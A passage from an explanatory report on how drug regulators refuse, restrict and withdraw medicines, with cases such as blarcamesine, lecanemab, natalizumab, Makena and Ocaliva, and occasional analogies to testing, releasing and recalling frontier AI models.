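Only patients who take the drug count towards n. If the heart failure trial has 3,000 participants and half of them take a placebo, the limit is 1 in 500. The company would need to give the drug to about 60,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 20,000. Even then, the drug might not have caused a single case, because people develop liver failure for other reasons.

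Trials therefore cannot rule out rare but severe harms. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 in 1,000 patients and a million people later take it, about 1,000 of them will suffer it. In the stroke example, an undetected fatal reaction at that rate would subtract another 3 points, leaving +18 at the best estimate and −4 at the low end. But any new drug could have such a hidden harm, so a regulator who always assumed there was one would refuse many good medicines.

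The same arithmetic applies to tests of an AI model. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 independent test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. That limit holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use.

### An Alzheimer's drug that failed the test

One of EMA's seven negative opinions in 2025 concerned blarcamesine, Anavex's drug for early Alzheimer's disease. EMA's *Withdrawal Assessment report Blarcamesine Anavex* (2026) explains the committee's reasoning in detail. Anavex had not asked EMA for scientific advice before applying.

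The application relied on one pivotal trial, in which 508 patients took the drug or a placebo for 48 weeks. The trial had to show an effect on both thinking and daily activities, but it did not show one on daily activities. Anavex then sought authorization for a subgroup of patients. It changed its choice of subgroup during the procedure and settled on patients with the usual form of the SIGMAR1 gene.

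The effects table for that subgroup shows how weak the evidence was. On an 85-point scale of cognitive problems, patients on the drug worsened by 3.0 points and those on placebo by 4.9. The difference of 1.9 points favoured the drug, but the confidence interval ran from 4.0 points better to 0.2 points worse, so chance could explain it. On a 78-point scale of daily activities, the drug and placebo groups declined by almost the same amount, 6.5 and 6.9 points respectively.

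The harms were much clearer. In the whole trial, 46% of patients on the drug had dizziness, compared with 9% on placebo, and 24% had confusion, compared with 3%. Serious adverse events affected 16.7% of patients on the drug and 10.1% on placebo. Almost a third of patients on the drug stopped taking it because of adverse events, compared with 7% on placebo. The European Academy of Neurology had told EMA that confusion would be an unacceptable side effect in a new Alzheimer's drug, because it would add to the burden of the disease.

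The committee also objected to the company's methods. Anavex had changed its analyses after learning which patients had received the drug, and the high dropout rate made the results harder to interpret. The 48-week trial was also too short, because EMA recommends at least 18 months for trials of drugs meant to slow Alzheimer's disease.

Across all the trials in the safety assessment, 488 patients had taken blarcamesine, which the committee considered far too few for such a common disease. By the rule of three, a harm that none of them suffered could still affect up to about 1 in 160 patients. Only 206 had taken the doses finally proposed for at least a year, so the limit is about 1 in 70 for a harm that takes a year to appear.

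Patients and relatives urged EMA to approve the drug. The committee agreed that patients needed new treatments, but found that the appeals contained no new data. In December 2025 it recommended refusal by consensus. Anavex asked for a re-examination and then withdrew its application on 25 March 2026, according to EMA's *Blarcamesine Anavex*, so the European Commission never formally refused the drug.

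Anavex had not shown that its medicine had any benefit, so the committee could reach its conclusion without deciding how much weight to give dizziness or confusion.

### When the benefit is real but may not matter

EMA refused to authorise Syfovre, a drug for geographic atrophy, because it concluded that the benefit shown in trials did not outweigh the risks. In this eye disease, patches of dead cells spread across the retina and destroy sight. EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Syfovre (pegcetacoplan)* (2025) describes two trials in 1,258 adults, which compared injections of the drug into the eye with a sham procedure. The drug slowed the growth of the patches, but the trials did not show that patients managed better in everyday life. Regular injections can also cause inflammation or another form of macular degeneration, either of which could make sight worse.

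EMA reached that conclusion more than once. Its *Assessment report Syfovre* (2025) explains that the agency annulled its first negative opinion after a court judgement on impartiality in another case cast doubt on the make-up of its expert group. The agency convened a new group, reached the same conclusion in June 2024 and confirmed it on re-examination in September. The formal refusal followed in December.

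Fierce Pharma's *Europe's CHMP turns down Apellis' pegcetacoplan appeal* reports that the FDA had approved the drug for the same disease in February 2023. The chief executive of Apellis, the manufacturer, said that several members of EMA's committee had also disagreed with the refusal. The value of slowing damage to the retina depends largely on whether it eventually preserves sight in a way patients notice, and the two-year trials did not settle that.

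## When is a medicine restricted instead of refused?

When a regulator finds a drug too dangerous to approve for everyone with the disease, it can approve the drug for some of those patients, or for use under supervision, instead of refusing it. Medicine regulators, like workplace safety regulators, consider how a danger could be reduced, and they call the resulting conditions risk minimization measures.

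### The conditions a regulator can impose

The mildest measures apply to every medicine. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) lists them as the official product description for doctors, the patient's leaflet, the label, the pack size and the prescription rules. The product description states what the drug is for (the indication) and when a patient must not take it (the contraindications). A small pack makes an overdose less likely. EMA expects these measures to deal with most risks.

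If routine measures are not enough, the company may have to send doctors a guide and a checklist, or give patients a card listing warning signs. In rare cases, where a serious risk could have especially severe effects, the regulator can also control supply so that only qualified doctors or accredited hospitals may use the drug.

The table shows how the main kinds of condition might apply to the invented stroke drug.

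| Condition | What it settles | Example for the stroke drug |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower indication | Who the drug is for | Only patients who have already had a stroke |
| Contraindication | Who must not take it | People with a bleeding disorder |
| Mandatory monitoring | What doctors must check | Regular blood tests |
| Controlled distribution | Who may prescribe, supply or receive it | Only registered hospitals, which list every patient |
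| Conditional authorization | What the company must still find out | A larger trial to measure the benefit more precisely |

In the United States, the strictest controls on medicines began as voluntary programmes. Manufacturers set up the early ones themselves, and in 2007 Congress authorized the FDA to require them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017). The agency can now demand a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety plan that goes beyond the label. Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the FDA may require that prescribers have special training, that only certified pharmacies dispense the drug, or that patients receive it only in settings such as hospitals. It may also require a test result before each patient gets the drug, monitoring afterwards, or a registry of everyone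 who takes it. Anthropic used a form of controlled distribution when it gave only selected organizations access to its Mythos model.

In the EU, the company writes a risk management plan. According to EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module V* (2017), the plan covers the drug's known and suspected risks, the gaps in knowledge, the studies to fill them and the measures to reduce the risks. The company updates the plan as it learns more.

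Conditional authorization deals with uncertainty, whereas the other conditions mostly deal with known harms. The balance of benefits and risks must already look favourable on the available evidence, but the company has to complete further studies while it sells the drug. The trial of the stroke drug left open whether it prevents 8 strokes per 1,000 patients or 52. If patients had no good alternative, a regulator could authorize it on condition that the company run a larger trial. Patients who took it in the meantime would bear the risk that the true figure was close to 8. The Commission can also require studies under an ordinary authorization.

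### When conditions are not enough

The law on medicines implies that a regulator should refuse a medicine only if no enforceable set of conditions would make its benefits outweigh its risks. This rule is almost explicit in the American statute, which lets the FDA impose its strictest controls on an effective drug that "can be approved only if, or would be withdrawn unless" those controls apply. If a drug is too dangerous to sell freely but acceptable under those controls, the FDA approves it with them. Regulators may also refuse a medicine only on grounds listed in law, so they generally cannot turn one down once its benefit-risk balance is favourable and the company has proved its quality and efficacy.

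No statute states the rule in those words. Conditions such as blood tests and registries can reduce a drug's harm, but they would not have made blarcamesine approvable, because it had no proven benefit. Drugs that were approved because of safety measures appear in the statistics as approvals, so anyone who looks only at refusals will underestimate how often regulators approve a drug with conditions.

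Before a medicine can be restricted, somebody also has to propose the conditions. In the United States, the FDA decides that a drug needs a REMS and tells the company, which must then submit a plan. In the EU, the committee can refuse the indication a company has asked for even though a narrower one would pass.

### A stroke drug with a vulnerable subgroup

The stroke drug scored +21 at the best estimate of its benefit and −1 at the low end of the confidence interval, so a cautious regulator would refuse it. Suppose a genetic test can identify the 100 patients in every 1,000 who suffer 8 of the 12 major bleeds and the one death. These patients get a tenth of the benefit, in proportion to their number.

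| Per 1,000 patients with the disease | Strokes prevented at the low end | Major bleeds | Deaths | Score at the low end | Score at the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat everyone | 8 | 12 | 1 | −1 | +21 |
| Doctors exclude the subgroup | 7.2 | 4 | 0 | +5.2 | +25 |
| Doctors treat half the subgroup anyway | 7.6 | 8 | 0.5 | +2.1 | +23 |

At the low end, excluding the subgroup allows less than one additional stroke and avoids eight bleeds and one death. With this restriction, a regulator who would otherwise refuse the drug for everyone can approve it for nine patients in ten.

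The exclusion does not have to work perfectly. If doctors treat half the subgroup anyway, or if the genetic test misses half of its members, the low-end score is still +2.1. It falls to zero only when about 84% of the subgroup take the drug. But if the drug did only slightly more good than harm in the other 900 patients, the score would fall to zero when a much smaller share of the subgroup took it.

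A regulator would also ask how the company found the subgroup. If 1,500 patients took the drug in the trial, there were about 18 major bleeds, 12 of them in the 150 people with the gene. A company that searches through enough subgroups will eventually find one with an unusual number of bleeds by chance. The exclusion is more convincing if there is a biological reason for it or if other studies have found the same pattern.

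### Lecanemab

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. In the main trial of 1,795 people, those on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point dementia scale after 18 months, compared with 1.66 points on placebo. The drug also caused swelling and bleeding in the brain. Most patients with these side effects had no symptoms, but some had large bleeds and needed hospital treatment. On 25 July 2024, EMA's committee recommended refusal because it judged the benefit too small to outweigh such risks (EMA, *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)*, 2024).

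The danger was greatest for people with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4. Eisai, the company that had applied, asked for a re-examination and proposed to exclude them. According to EMA's *Assessment report* on lecanemab, 32.6% of patients with two copies had brain swelling while taking the drug, compared with 8.9% of the other patients who took it. Patients with two copies made up about 16% of those who took the drug but had about 41% of the cases of swelling. They also seemed to benefit little, since the drug's advantage over placebo on the main scale was slightly larger when they were left out of the analysis.

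Eisai proposed this restriction after seeing the results, which would normally make a regulator suspicious. Anavex had also turned to a genetic subgroup, without success. But lecanemab had slowed the disease in the trial as a whole, so Eisai did not need the subgroup to prove that the drug worked. The researchers had also planned the analysis by ApoE4 status in advance, and other drugs that target amyloid cause the same problem in the same group of patients.

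The committee also barred anyone already taking an anticoagulant from starting lecanemab. Three patients had died with brain swelling or bleeding in the extension of the trial, and all three were taking blood-thinning or clot-dissolving drugs at the time. In the main trial, 2 of the 78 patients who took lecanemab with an anticoagulant had a large brain bleed, compared with none of 70 on placebo. These numbers are too small to prove a link. Doctors must scan each patient's brain before treatment and again before the 5th, 7th and 14th doses. They must also register each patient in a central system before the first infusion, and Eisai must run a study of all patients treated in the EU.

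On 14 November 2024, a majority of the committee recommended authorization on these terms. The Commission then asked whether newer safety data changed the opinion, and whether the conditions were worded clearly enough for people to carry them out correctly. The committee stood by its opinion (EMA, *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)*, 2024). The authorization followed on 15 April 2025 (EMA, *Leqembi*).

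The members who voted against authorization still doubted that patients would notice the benefit. They pointed out that the access programme would help doctors choose the right patients but would not make the drug less dangerous for those patients. Swelling affected 8.9% of the remaining patients on lecanemab and 1.3% on placebo, and one of the three patients who died had no copy of ApoE4. The conditions removed much of the risk, but the committee still had to decide whether a small benefit justified the risk that remained.

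### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, returned to the market after its makers withdrew it. The FDA approved it in November 2004 because it reduced flare-ups in relapsing multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system. On 28 February 2005, Biogen Idec and Elan suspended sales after two patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection. A third case came to light in a trial of the drug for Crohn's disease (Pharmacy Times, 2007). Two of the three patients died, according to Peck (2006).

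The Medical Letter, a bulletin for prescribers, puts the number of patients treated at about 3,000. Three cases among that many patients is a rate of about 1 in 1,000, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly have been from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 340.

The FDA halted the trials. It allowed one to resume in February 2006, after a re-examination of earlier participants found no more cases, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*. In March the agency consulted its outside advisers. Patients knew that the drug could kill them but strongly favoured its return, according to slides published by the National Academies. The advisers unanimously endorsed its return with major restrictions, and the FDA cleared the drug in June 2006.

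Doctors were to prescribe natalizumab on its own, because two of the three infected patients had been taking it with other treatment. They were generally to reserve it for patients who could not tolerate another multiple sclerosis drug or had not responded well to one. The Hospitalist reported that prescribers, infusion centres, the centres' pharmacies and patients all had to register with a programme called TOUCH. Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, noted in a presentation that patients in the United States had been able to get the drug only through TOUCH since 2006.

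Lecanemab's restrictions excluded the patients known to be most at risk. The FDA could not do the same for natalizumab because it did not yet know who those patients were, and it hoped the programme would help identify them. But it could reserve the drug for people with more to gain, such as patients whom other treatments had failed. A risk of 1 in 1,000 may be worth taking for them but not for someone with a safer option. Enrolling patients in the programme also gave doctors a better chance of catching an infection early.

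### Once the benefits outweigh the risks

With the subgroup excluded, the stroke drug scores +5.2 even at the low end. Suppose a monthly blood test would prevent two of the four remaining bleeds, adding one point. Does the law require the test?

In the United States, the FDA can require a REMS only if the plan is necessary to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The stroke drug's benefits already outweigh its risks, so the agency could mention the test on the label but could not use a REMS to make it a condition of supply. Under the statute, the strictest controls must also be proportionate to the specific risk and must not make it unduly hard for patients to get the drug, particularly those who are seriously ill or live far from medical care.

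EMA's guideline on risk minimization sets a similar threshold. Regulators should require additional measures only if they consider them necessary to keep the benefit-risk balance positive, and should take into account the burden on patients and health systems. On that reading, the stroke drug does not need the monthly test.

Other European texts are more demanding. EUPATI's *Risk management* describes the objective as continuously trying to make a medicine's benefits exceed its risks "by the greatest achievable margin", and EMA's guideline on risk management plans sets the same aim. EU law also requires companies to evaluate new information, consider ways to reduce or prevent risk, and take appropriate measures as necessary, which is the closest medicines law comes to a duty to keep reducing risk.

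Taken literally, aiming for the greatest achievable margin would mean requiring the monthly test. But that aim is set out in guidance, with no rule for how much money or trouble a company must accept to gain one more point. The ALARP duty in UK workplace law has such a rule, and would require the test unless the money and trouble involved were grossly disproportionate to the bleeds it prevented.

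Companies must keep checking their existing measures. In the United States, a company must assess its REMS within 18 months, again within three years, and in the seventh year. These reviews can lead to lighter controls as well as stricter ones. The FDA can remove a measure that is no longer needed, and EMA expects companies to drop some special measures once the precautions have become routine medical practice.

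### Whether doctors follow the conditions

The stroke drug's score of +2.1 assumed that doctors would obey the exclusion for half the patients in the subgroup. A regulator has to make such a guess before approving a drug with restrictions, because the people who apply the restrictions work in thousands of clinics that neither the regulator nor the company runs.

Under Eisai's proposed access programme for lecanemab, the doctor logs on to a website and answers mostly yes-or-no questions, including whether the patient has two copies of ApoE4. The system displays a warning if an answer conflicts with the approved use, and it rejects incomplete forms. These checks should stop a doctor who has forgotten the rules. They offer less protection against a wrong answer, because the doctor answers questions about the test and the scan without submitting the detailed results.

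The committee's dissenting members doubted that ordinary clinics would carry out all the genetic tests and repeated scans. They also expected patients outside trials to have more illnesses and take more medicines, which could make the side effects worse. These were predictions, since lecanemab was not yet on sale in the EU. Alzheimer Europe (2025) reports that it went on sale in Austria on 25 August 2025 and in Germany on 1 September, with access programmes in both countries. Eisai's annual progress reports on its study of all EU patients were due to start in September 2026. The dissenters warned that the study's results would be hard to interpret because it would have no untreated patients for comparison.

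When a risk is important enough to need a study, EMA's guideline on risk minimization suggests a first evaluation of the measures within 12 to 24 months and an overall one within four years. The company has to find out whether its materials reached doctors, whether doctors understood them and changed what they prescribed, and whether fewer patients came to harm. A measure can fail at any of these points. For example, a survey might find that nearly every doctor knows about a contraindication, while prescription records show that many patients who have it still receive the drug. EMA therefore considers figures on prescriptions and health outcomes particularly important.

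The guideline warns that restrictions can also lead doctors to stop giving a medicine to patients who would benefit from it, or to switch them to one that is less safe for them. If warnings about the stroke drug deterred doctors from treating a quarter of the 900 eligible patients, about seven more people would have strokes, based on the best estimate of the drug's benefit.

If evidence shows that a REMS is not working, the FDA can order the company to propose changes, normally within 120 days. But tighter rules may not help if clinics are already ignoring the existing ones. A drug that was acceptable only with restrictions may then do more harm than good, even though the drug itself has not changed.

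## How is a medicine withdrawn after it has been approved?

A regulator can withdraw some or all of a medicine's approval if clinics ignore its restrictions or a later trial shows that it works less well than the first trial suggested. Withdrawing approval is harder than refusing it because the regulator has to open the case itself, the company usually keeps selling the medicine while contesting the withdrawal, and some patients already depend on it.

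### Powers in the European Union

Article 116 of Directive 2001/83/EC lets authorities vary, suspend or revoke an authorization. A variation changes the authorization's terms, for instance by removing an indication or adding a contraindication. A suspension stops sales until the company resolves the problem, and a revocation ends the authorization.

The authorities must take one of these steps if they conclude that the medicine is harmful, lacks efficacy, has an unfavourable benefit-risk balance or does not have the declared composition. They may also do so, but do not have to, if the company gave incorrect data, broke a condition of the authorization or departed from the approved manufacturing process.

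Suppose a regulator approved the invented stroke drug because its best estimate was that the drug prevents 30 strokes per 1,000 patients, and a larger trial then shows that it prevents only 8. The drug's score falls to −1, so the regulator has to act. It does not have to revoke the authorization, because a variation excluding patients with the dangerous gene would bring the score back up to +5.2.

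Article 20 of *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) sets out the review procedure, known as a referral, for medicines approved through EMA. A national authority or the European Commission raises a concern, and the Commission asks EMA for an opinion by a deadline that depends on the urgency. If the concern comes from safety monitoring, EMA's safety committee makes a recommendation before the main committee gives its opinion. The company gets a chance to explain itself "whenever practicable", and the Commission then takes a binding decision. Other referrals can cover a whole class of medicines that share a problem.

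The Commission can impose temporary measures at any stage, with immediate effect. In an emergency, a member state can suspend a medicine's use on its own territory, informing the Commission and EMA by the next working day. European authorities can therefore stop a medicine's use before they finish assessing the evidence.

Conditional authorizations are easier to end. They last one year at a time, whereas an ordinary authorization lasts five years and, once renewed, usually has no time limit. If a company does not complete the studies it promised, the Commission must vary, suspend or revoke its conditional authorization.

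### Powers in the United States

Under section 505(e) of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), the FDA must notify the company and offer it a hearing before withdrawing an ordinary approval. The FDA must withdraw the approval if it finds that the drug is unsafe, that new evidence means the drug is no longer shown to be safe, or that new information means there is no longer substantial evidence that the drug works. An untrue statement of a material fact in the application is also a ground for withdrawal.

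If a drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend its approval immediately, and the company gets an expedited hearing afterwards. The statute forbids the Secretary to delegate this decision, so the FDA cannot make it.

The FDA can withdraw a drug more quickly if it has accelerated approval. The agency grants this approval to drugs for serious diseases based on an early measure, such as tumour growth, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA may withdraw the approval if the trial fails to verify the benefit. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the withdrawal procedure used until the end of 2022. The company had 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its data,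 and a committee of outside advisers attended the hearing and voted. In December 2022 Congress replaced the hearing with a written appeal and a meeting with the agency, but left cases already under way on the old procedure.

### Who has to prove what

The company bears the burden of proof before approval, but afterwards the regulator has to start the case and justify its findings. How much the regulator must prove depends on the ground it uses for withdrawal.

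In the United States, the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the old and new evidence together no longer amount to substantial evidence that the drug works. It does not have to prove that the drug is ineffective, but it does need new information and cannot reopen the decision only because it has changed its mind about the original application.

In the EU, lack of efficacy is harder to establish after approval than before it. Unconvincing evidence is enough for a refusal, but under Article 116 an approved medicine counts as lacking efficacy only if the authority concludes that "therapeutic results cannot be obtained" from it. That would be very hard to show for a drug with two conflicting trials. Authorities can instead rely on the benefit-risk balance, since a doubtful benefit may not justify even a modest risk. EMA can also ask a company at any time for data showing that the balance is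 still favourable, and the company must answer fully and promptly.

Approval removes only part of the company's burden of proof. The company no longer has to come forward with proof to keep the drug on the market, but once new evidence calls the drug into question, any remaining doubt can still count against the company.

### Makena

Makena is an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who are carrying one baby and have given birth prematurely before. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011, after a trial in which it reduced births before 37 weeks. The trial did not show that the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second trial.

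The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women. Its 2019 results showed no effect on the babies' health or on premature births. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the medicine on 5 October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing nine days later. The agency took ten months to grant the hearing and another fourteen to hold it, while the two sides disputed documents, the questions for the advisers and other points of procedure.

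At the hearing, the manufacturer, Covis, accepted that the second trial had not confirmed the benefit but argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States. Covis pointed to an apparent benefit in a subgroup of 87 higher-risk women, on a measure it had devised after the trial. The drug centre replied that neither trial provided much evidence that women at higher risk responded more strongly.

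Covis also wanted to keep the drug on sale while it ran another trial, which it expected to take four to six years. It presented a survey in which 80% of doctors said they were likely to recommend such a trial to a patient if Makena remained approved, but only 15% if the FDA had withdrawn it. But the patients' representative among the advisers said that if the drug was on the market, she would find a way to get it instead of accepting the chance of a placebo. The drug centre added that keeping an unproven drug approved would undermine the accelerated pathway, because early access is defensible only if the FDA removes the drugs that fail.

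The advisers voted 15–0 that the second trial had not verified the benefit and 14–1 against leaving Makena on the market during another trial. Thirteen voted that the evidence as a whole did not show that the drug worked, one voted that it did, and one abstained. The member who abstained reasoned that nobody had shown the drug to be ineffective. A colleague agreed about the uncertainty but drew the opposite conclusion, because no study can prove that a drug has no effect. If the FDA had needed such proof, Makena could have stayed on sale indefinitely.

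In April 2023 the FDA's Commissioner and Chief Scientist withdrew Makena's approval with immediate effect. They reasoned that "no level of risk is justified" when a drug has not been shown to be effective, according to FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*. Under the law, the FDA "may" withdraw a drug after a failed confirmatory trial, but does not have to. Covis cited two other drugs, midodrine and gefitinib, that the agency had left on the market in that situation.

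### Avastin and rimonabant

A regulator judges benefits and risks separately for each indication, or approved use, so it can remove one and leave the others. The FDA gave the cancer drug Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it had a modest effect on tumour growth. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a later trial did not show that it lengthened patients' lives, and it exposed them to life-threatening side effects. The FDA proposed removing the indication in December 2010 and did so in November 2011. Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers, including those of the colon and lung, so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer. The EMA reviewed the evidence and kept a breast cancer indication for Avastin in combination with one chemotherapy drug, paclitaxel.

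The EU authorized rimonabant, a weight-loss drug made by Sanofi-Aventis, in June 2006. A year later, the FDA's advisers voted unanimously against it because of depression and suicidal thoughts among patients in the trials, and the company withdrew its American application.

EMA's committee first tried to restrict the use of the obesity drug rimonabant, advising in July 2007 against giving it to patients who had major depression or were taking antidepressants. In October 2008 the committee concluded that the drug roughly doubled the risk of psychiatric disorders, and that patients in ordinary practice benefited less than those in the trials because they soon stopped taking it. It recommended suspending the authorization, which the company later gave up. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reports that, of the withdrawn obesity drugs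 it reviewed, rimonabant had the shortest interval between launch and the first published report of an adverse reaction, at less than a year.

### Obeticholic acid

The most recent of these cases is obeticholic acid (Ocaliva), a treatment for primary biliary cholangitis. In this disease, the immune system gradually destroys the bile ducts in the liver. The Cyprus Press and Information Office's *EMA recommends revoking conditional marketing authorisation for Ocaliva* (2024) reports that the EU gave Ocaliva conditional authorization in 2016 because it lowered two markers of liver damage in the blood. The confirmatory trial then found no difference between Ocaliva and a placebo in how many patients died or got worse.

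On 27 June 2024, EMA's committee recommended revoking Ocaliva's authorization, and the European Commission revoked it on 30 August. Five days later, the President of the EU's General Court suspended the revocation at the request of Advanz, the company that sold the drug in Europe. This made Ocaliva legal again until late November, when the court let the revocation take effect (Moran (2024), *PBC therapy Ocaliva gets conditional nod revoked in Europe*).

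Ocaliva remained on sale in the United States for almost another year. In September 2025 its American seller, Intercept, announced that it would withdraw the drug voluntarily, after the FDA had asked it to.

### How long removal takes

The table compares the four cases, starting from the regulator's first formal move against the drug.

| Medicine | Authorized | Formal move to remove it | Off the market | Time between |
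|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makena (US) | 2011 | Proposal, October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months |
| Avastin for breast cancer (US) | 2008 | Proposal, December 2010 | November 2011 (this use only) | 11 months |
| Ocaliva (EU) | 2016 | Recommendation, June 2024 | November 2024 | 5 months |
| Rimonabant (EU) | 2006 | Recommendation, October 2008 | By the end of 2008 | Under 3 months |

The comparison flatters Europe. EMA makes its recommendation after reviewing the evidence, whereas the FDA's proposal comes before the hearing.

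A refusal can also take a year or more, but nobody can buy the drug while the company contests it, so delay costs the company money. A drug facing withdrawal generally stays on sale during the appeal, and the company keeps earning money from it. If 100,000 patients took the stroke drug during a year of appeals, and the larger trial's estimate of its benefit were correct, the drug would prevent 800 strokes but cause 1,200 major bleeds and 100 deaths.

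*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) measured delays in withdrawing medicines across six decades. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first withdrawal in any country was ten years. Three of those years came after the first published report of the adverse reaction, and in a quarter of cases this stage took eight years or more. Only 9% of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 39% were withdrawn in just one country.

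These figures overstate the avoidable delay because the study measures delay from the first report, which may be one doctor's suspicion about one patient. Regulators who acted on every such report would remove many good drugs. The study also leaves out drugs like Makena, whose main problem was that they did not work.

Medicines were often withdrawn on weak evidence. In 71% of cases, the evidence consisted of case reports and similar studies without a proper comparison group. The share was lower, at 35%, for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, which suggests that regulators had become more demanding or had more data by the end of the period.

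Even reported deaths did not reliably speed up withdrawal. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), an earlier study by the same researchers, examined how soon 95 drugs were withdrawn after the first reported death. Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 38% left the market in at least one country within a year, but 47% took more than two years. The delay had not shortened over 60 years, although deaths were being reported sooner after launch. The paper recommended that regulators consider suspending a drug early, while they investigate.

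### Why companies leave voluntarily

Many companies withdraw a drug before the regulator can force them to, just as many applicants withdraw their applications before a refusal. For example, the makers of natalizumab suspended sales themselves after the first brain infections. A company that expects to lose a hearing can avoid its cost and keep some control over the timing and public explanation of the withdrawal.

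The FDA encourages companies to agree to a withdrawal. Under its rule on *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, it can tell a company that a problem is serious enough to justify removing the drug, and ask the company to give up its right to a hearing. If the company agrees, the FDA publishes a short summary of both sides' views. The agency gets the drug off the market without years of litigation, as it did with the opioid painkiller Opana ER in 2017, and the company avoids a contested ruling.

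Covis waited until March 2023, four years after the failed trial, to offer to withdraw Makena, and it asked for at least 21 weeks to wind down sales. The Commissioner and Chief Scientist refused and issued their withdrawal order the following month.

When a company withdraws a medicine voluntarily, the real reason can also stay hidden. When European regulators withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because it damaged the liver, the manufacturer said it was taking the drug off the market for commercial reasons. EU law now requires a company that takes a medicine off the market to tell EMA why, and to declare whether the reason would have justified revoking the medicine's authorisation.

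### What patients already taking the drug lose

Withdrawing a medicine takes it away from people who may believe that it is working, whereas a refusal disappoints patients who hope for a new treatment. Several women told the Makena hearing that the drug had helped them. They could not know whether they would have carried their babies to term without it, so the FDA relied on the trials.

Makena's withdrawal left no approved drug for its purpose. Covis wanted the wind-down partly so that pregnant women could finish their course. The FDA's leaders saw no reason to continue a treatment that had not been shown to work, but BioPharma Dive reported that they left the drug centre free to let current patients finish. The agency advised those patients to talk to their doctors.

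The order made it unlawful to distribute Makena across state lines, but it did not recover the doses already in clinics and pharmacies. The FDA accepted that some doctors might use up their stock. This limit would matter far more for an AI model that users had already downloaded. Pharmacies could also keep preparing injections from the same active ingredient under certain conditions, and the FDA does not review these injections for safety, effectiveness or quality before sale. One adviser had voted to keep Makena partly because she feared that women would turn to the pharmacy-made versions.

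Patients on Ocaliva had more options. *Ocaliva approval in Europe withdrawn following data re-assessment* (Barrie, 2024) reports that those already taking it in Europe could continue through compassionate access or named-patient programmes. Others could switch to a newer drug, elafibranor. *Elafibranor Lowers ALP in PBC Patients Switching From Obeticholic Acid* (Brooks, 2026) reports that alkaline phosphatase, a marker of liver damage, fell by an average of 33% within six months in patients who switched. That is encouraging, but alkaline phosphatase is one of the two markers on which the EU had authorized Ocaliva.

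## Do medicine regulators count harm to people who do not take the medicine?

The patients who take a medicine bear most of its risk and also get any benefit. The people who developed brain infections on natalizumab had taken it to control their own disease. The risks of a frontier AI model spread more widely. If criminals use one to shut down a hospital's computers, the victims may be patients who have never used AI. Medicine refusals are a good precedent for withholding such a model only if regulators also count harm to people who do not take the medicine.

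Medicine regulators usually count little of the harm to people who do not take the medicine. The main exceptions concern opioids, antibiotics given to animals and, under the new EU legislation, pollution. In some of these cases the regulator also stops counting the product's benefits.

### What the benefit-risk balance leaves out

FDA's *Final Decision of the Commissioner*, a 2005 ruling on an antibiotic for poultry, explains that the agency judges a human medicine by asking whether a patient faces more risk from taking it than from not taking it. The FDA has read the word "safe" this way since 1938. An earlier commissioner told Congress in the 1960s that the dictionary meaning would have forced the agency to take insulin off the market. The comparison covers only health, so the agency does not count the jobs a drug creates as a benefit.

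Under the American statute, regulators also judge whether a drug is safe under the conditions of use on its label. The comparison therefore excludes harm to a teenager who takes a relative's painkillers to get high, both because the teenager is not the patient and because no label recommends that use.

The EU's 2001 directive is broader. Under it, regulators weigh a medicine's positive therapeutic effects against the risks to patients' health or to public health, which can include the health of people who never take the medicine. Since a 2010 amendment, harm from misuse and abuse has also counted as an adverse reaction. But the directive excludes environmental damage from this comparison.

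Regulators everywhere do consider harm to the unborn child, who never chose to take the drug. When the FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, it required a controlled distribution programme with pregnancy tests and contraception, because no benefit to the mother would have made the birth defects acceptable. The programme aimed to prevent any exposure during pregnancy, so the agency could approve the drug without deciding how many birth defects its benefits would justify.

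### Opana ER

Opana ER was a slow-release tablet of the opioid painkiller oxymorphone. Its maker, Endo, reformulated the tablets to make them harder to crush and snort. *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request* (Brennan, 2017) reported that people who abused the drug then switched from snorting to injecting it. Shared needles can spread infections, and FDA (2017) linked injection of the drug to the transmission of HIV and hepatitis C. The harm could therefore reach people who had never taken Opana ER, such as the sexual partners of those who injected it.

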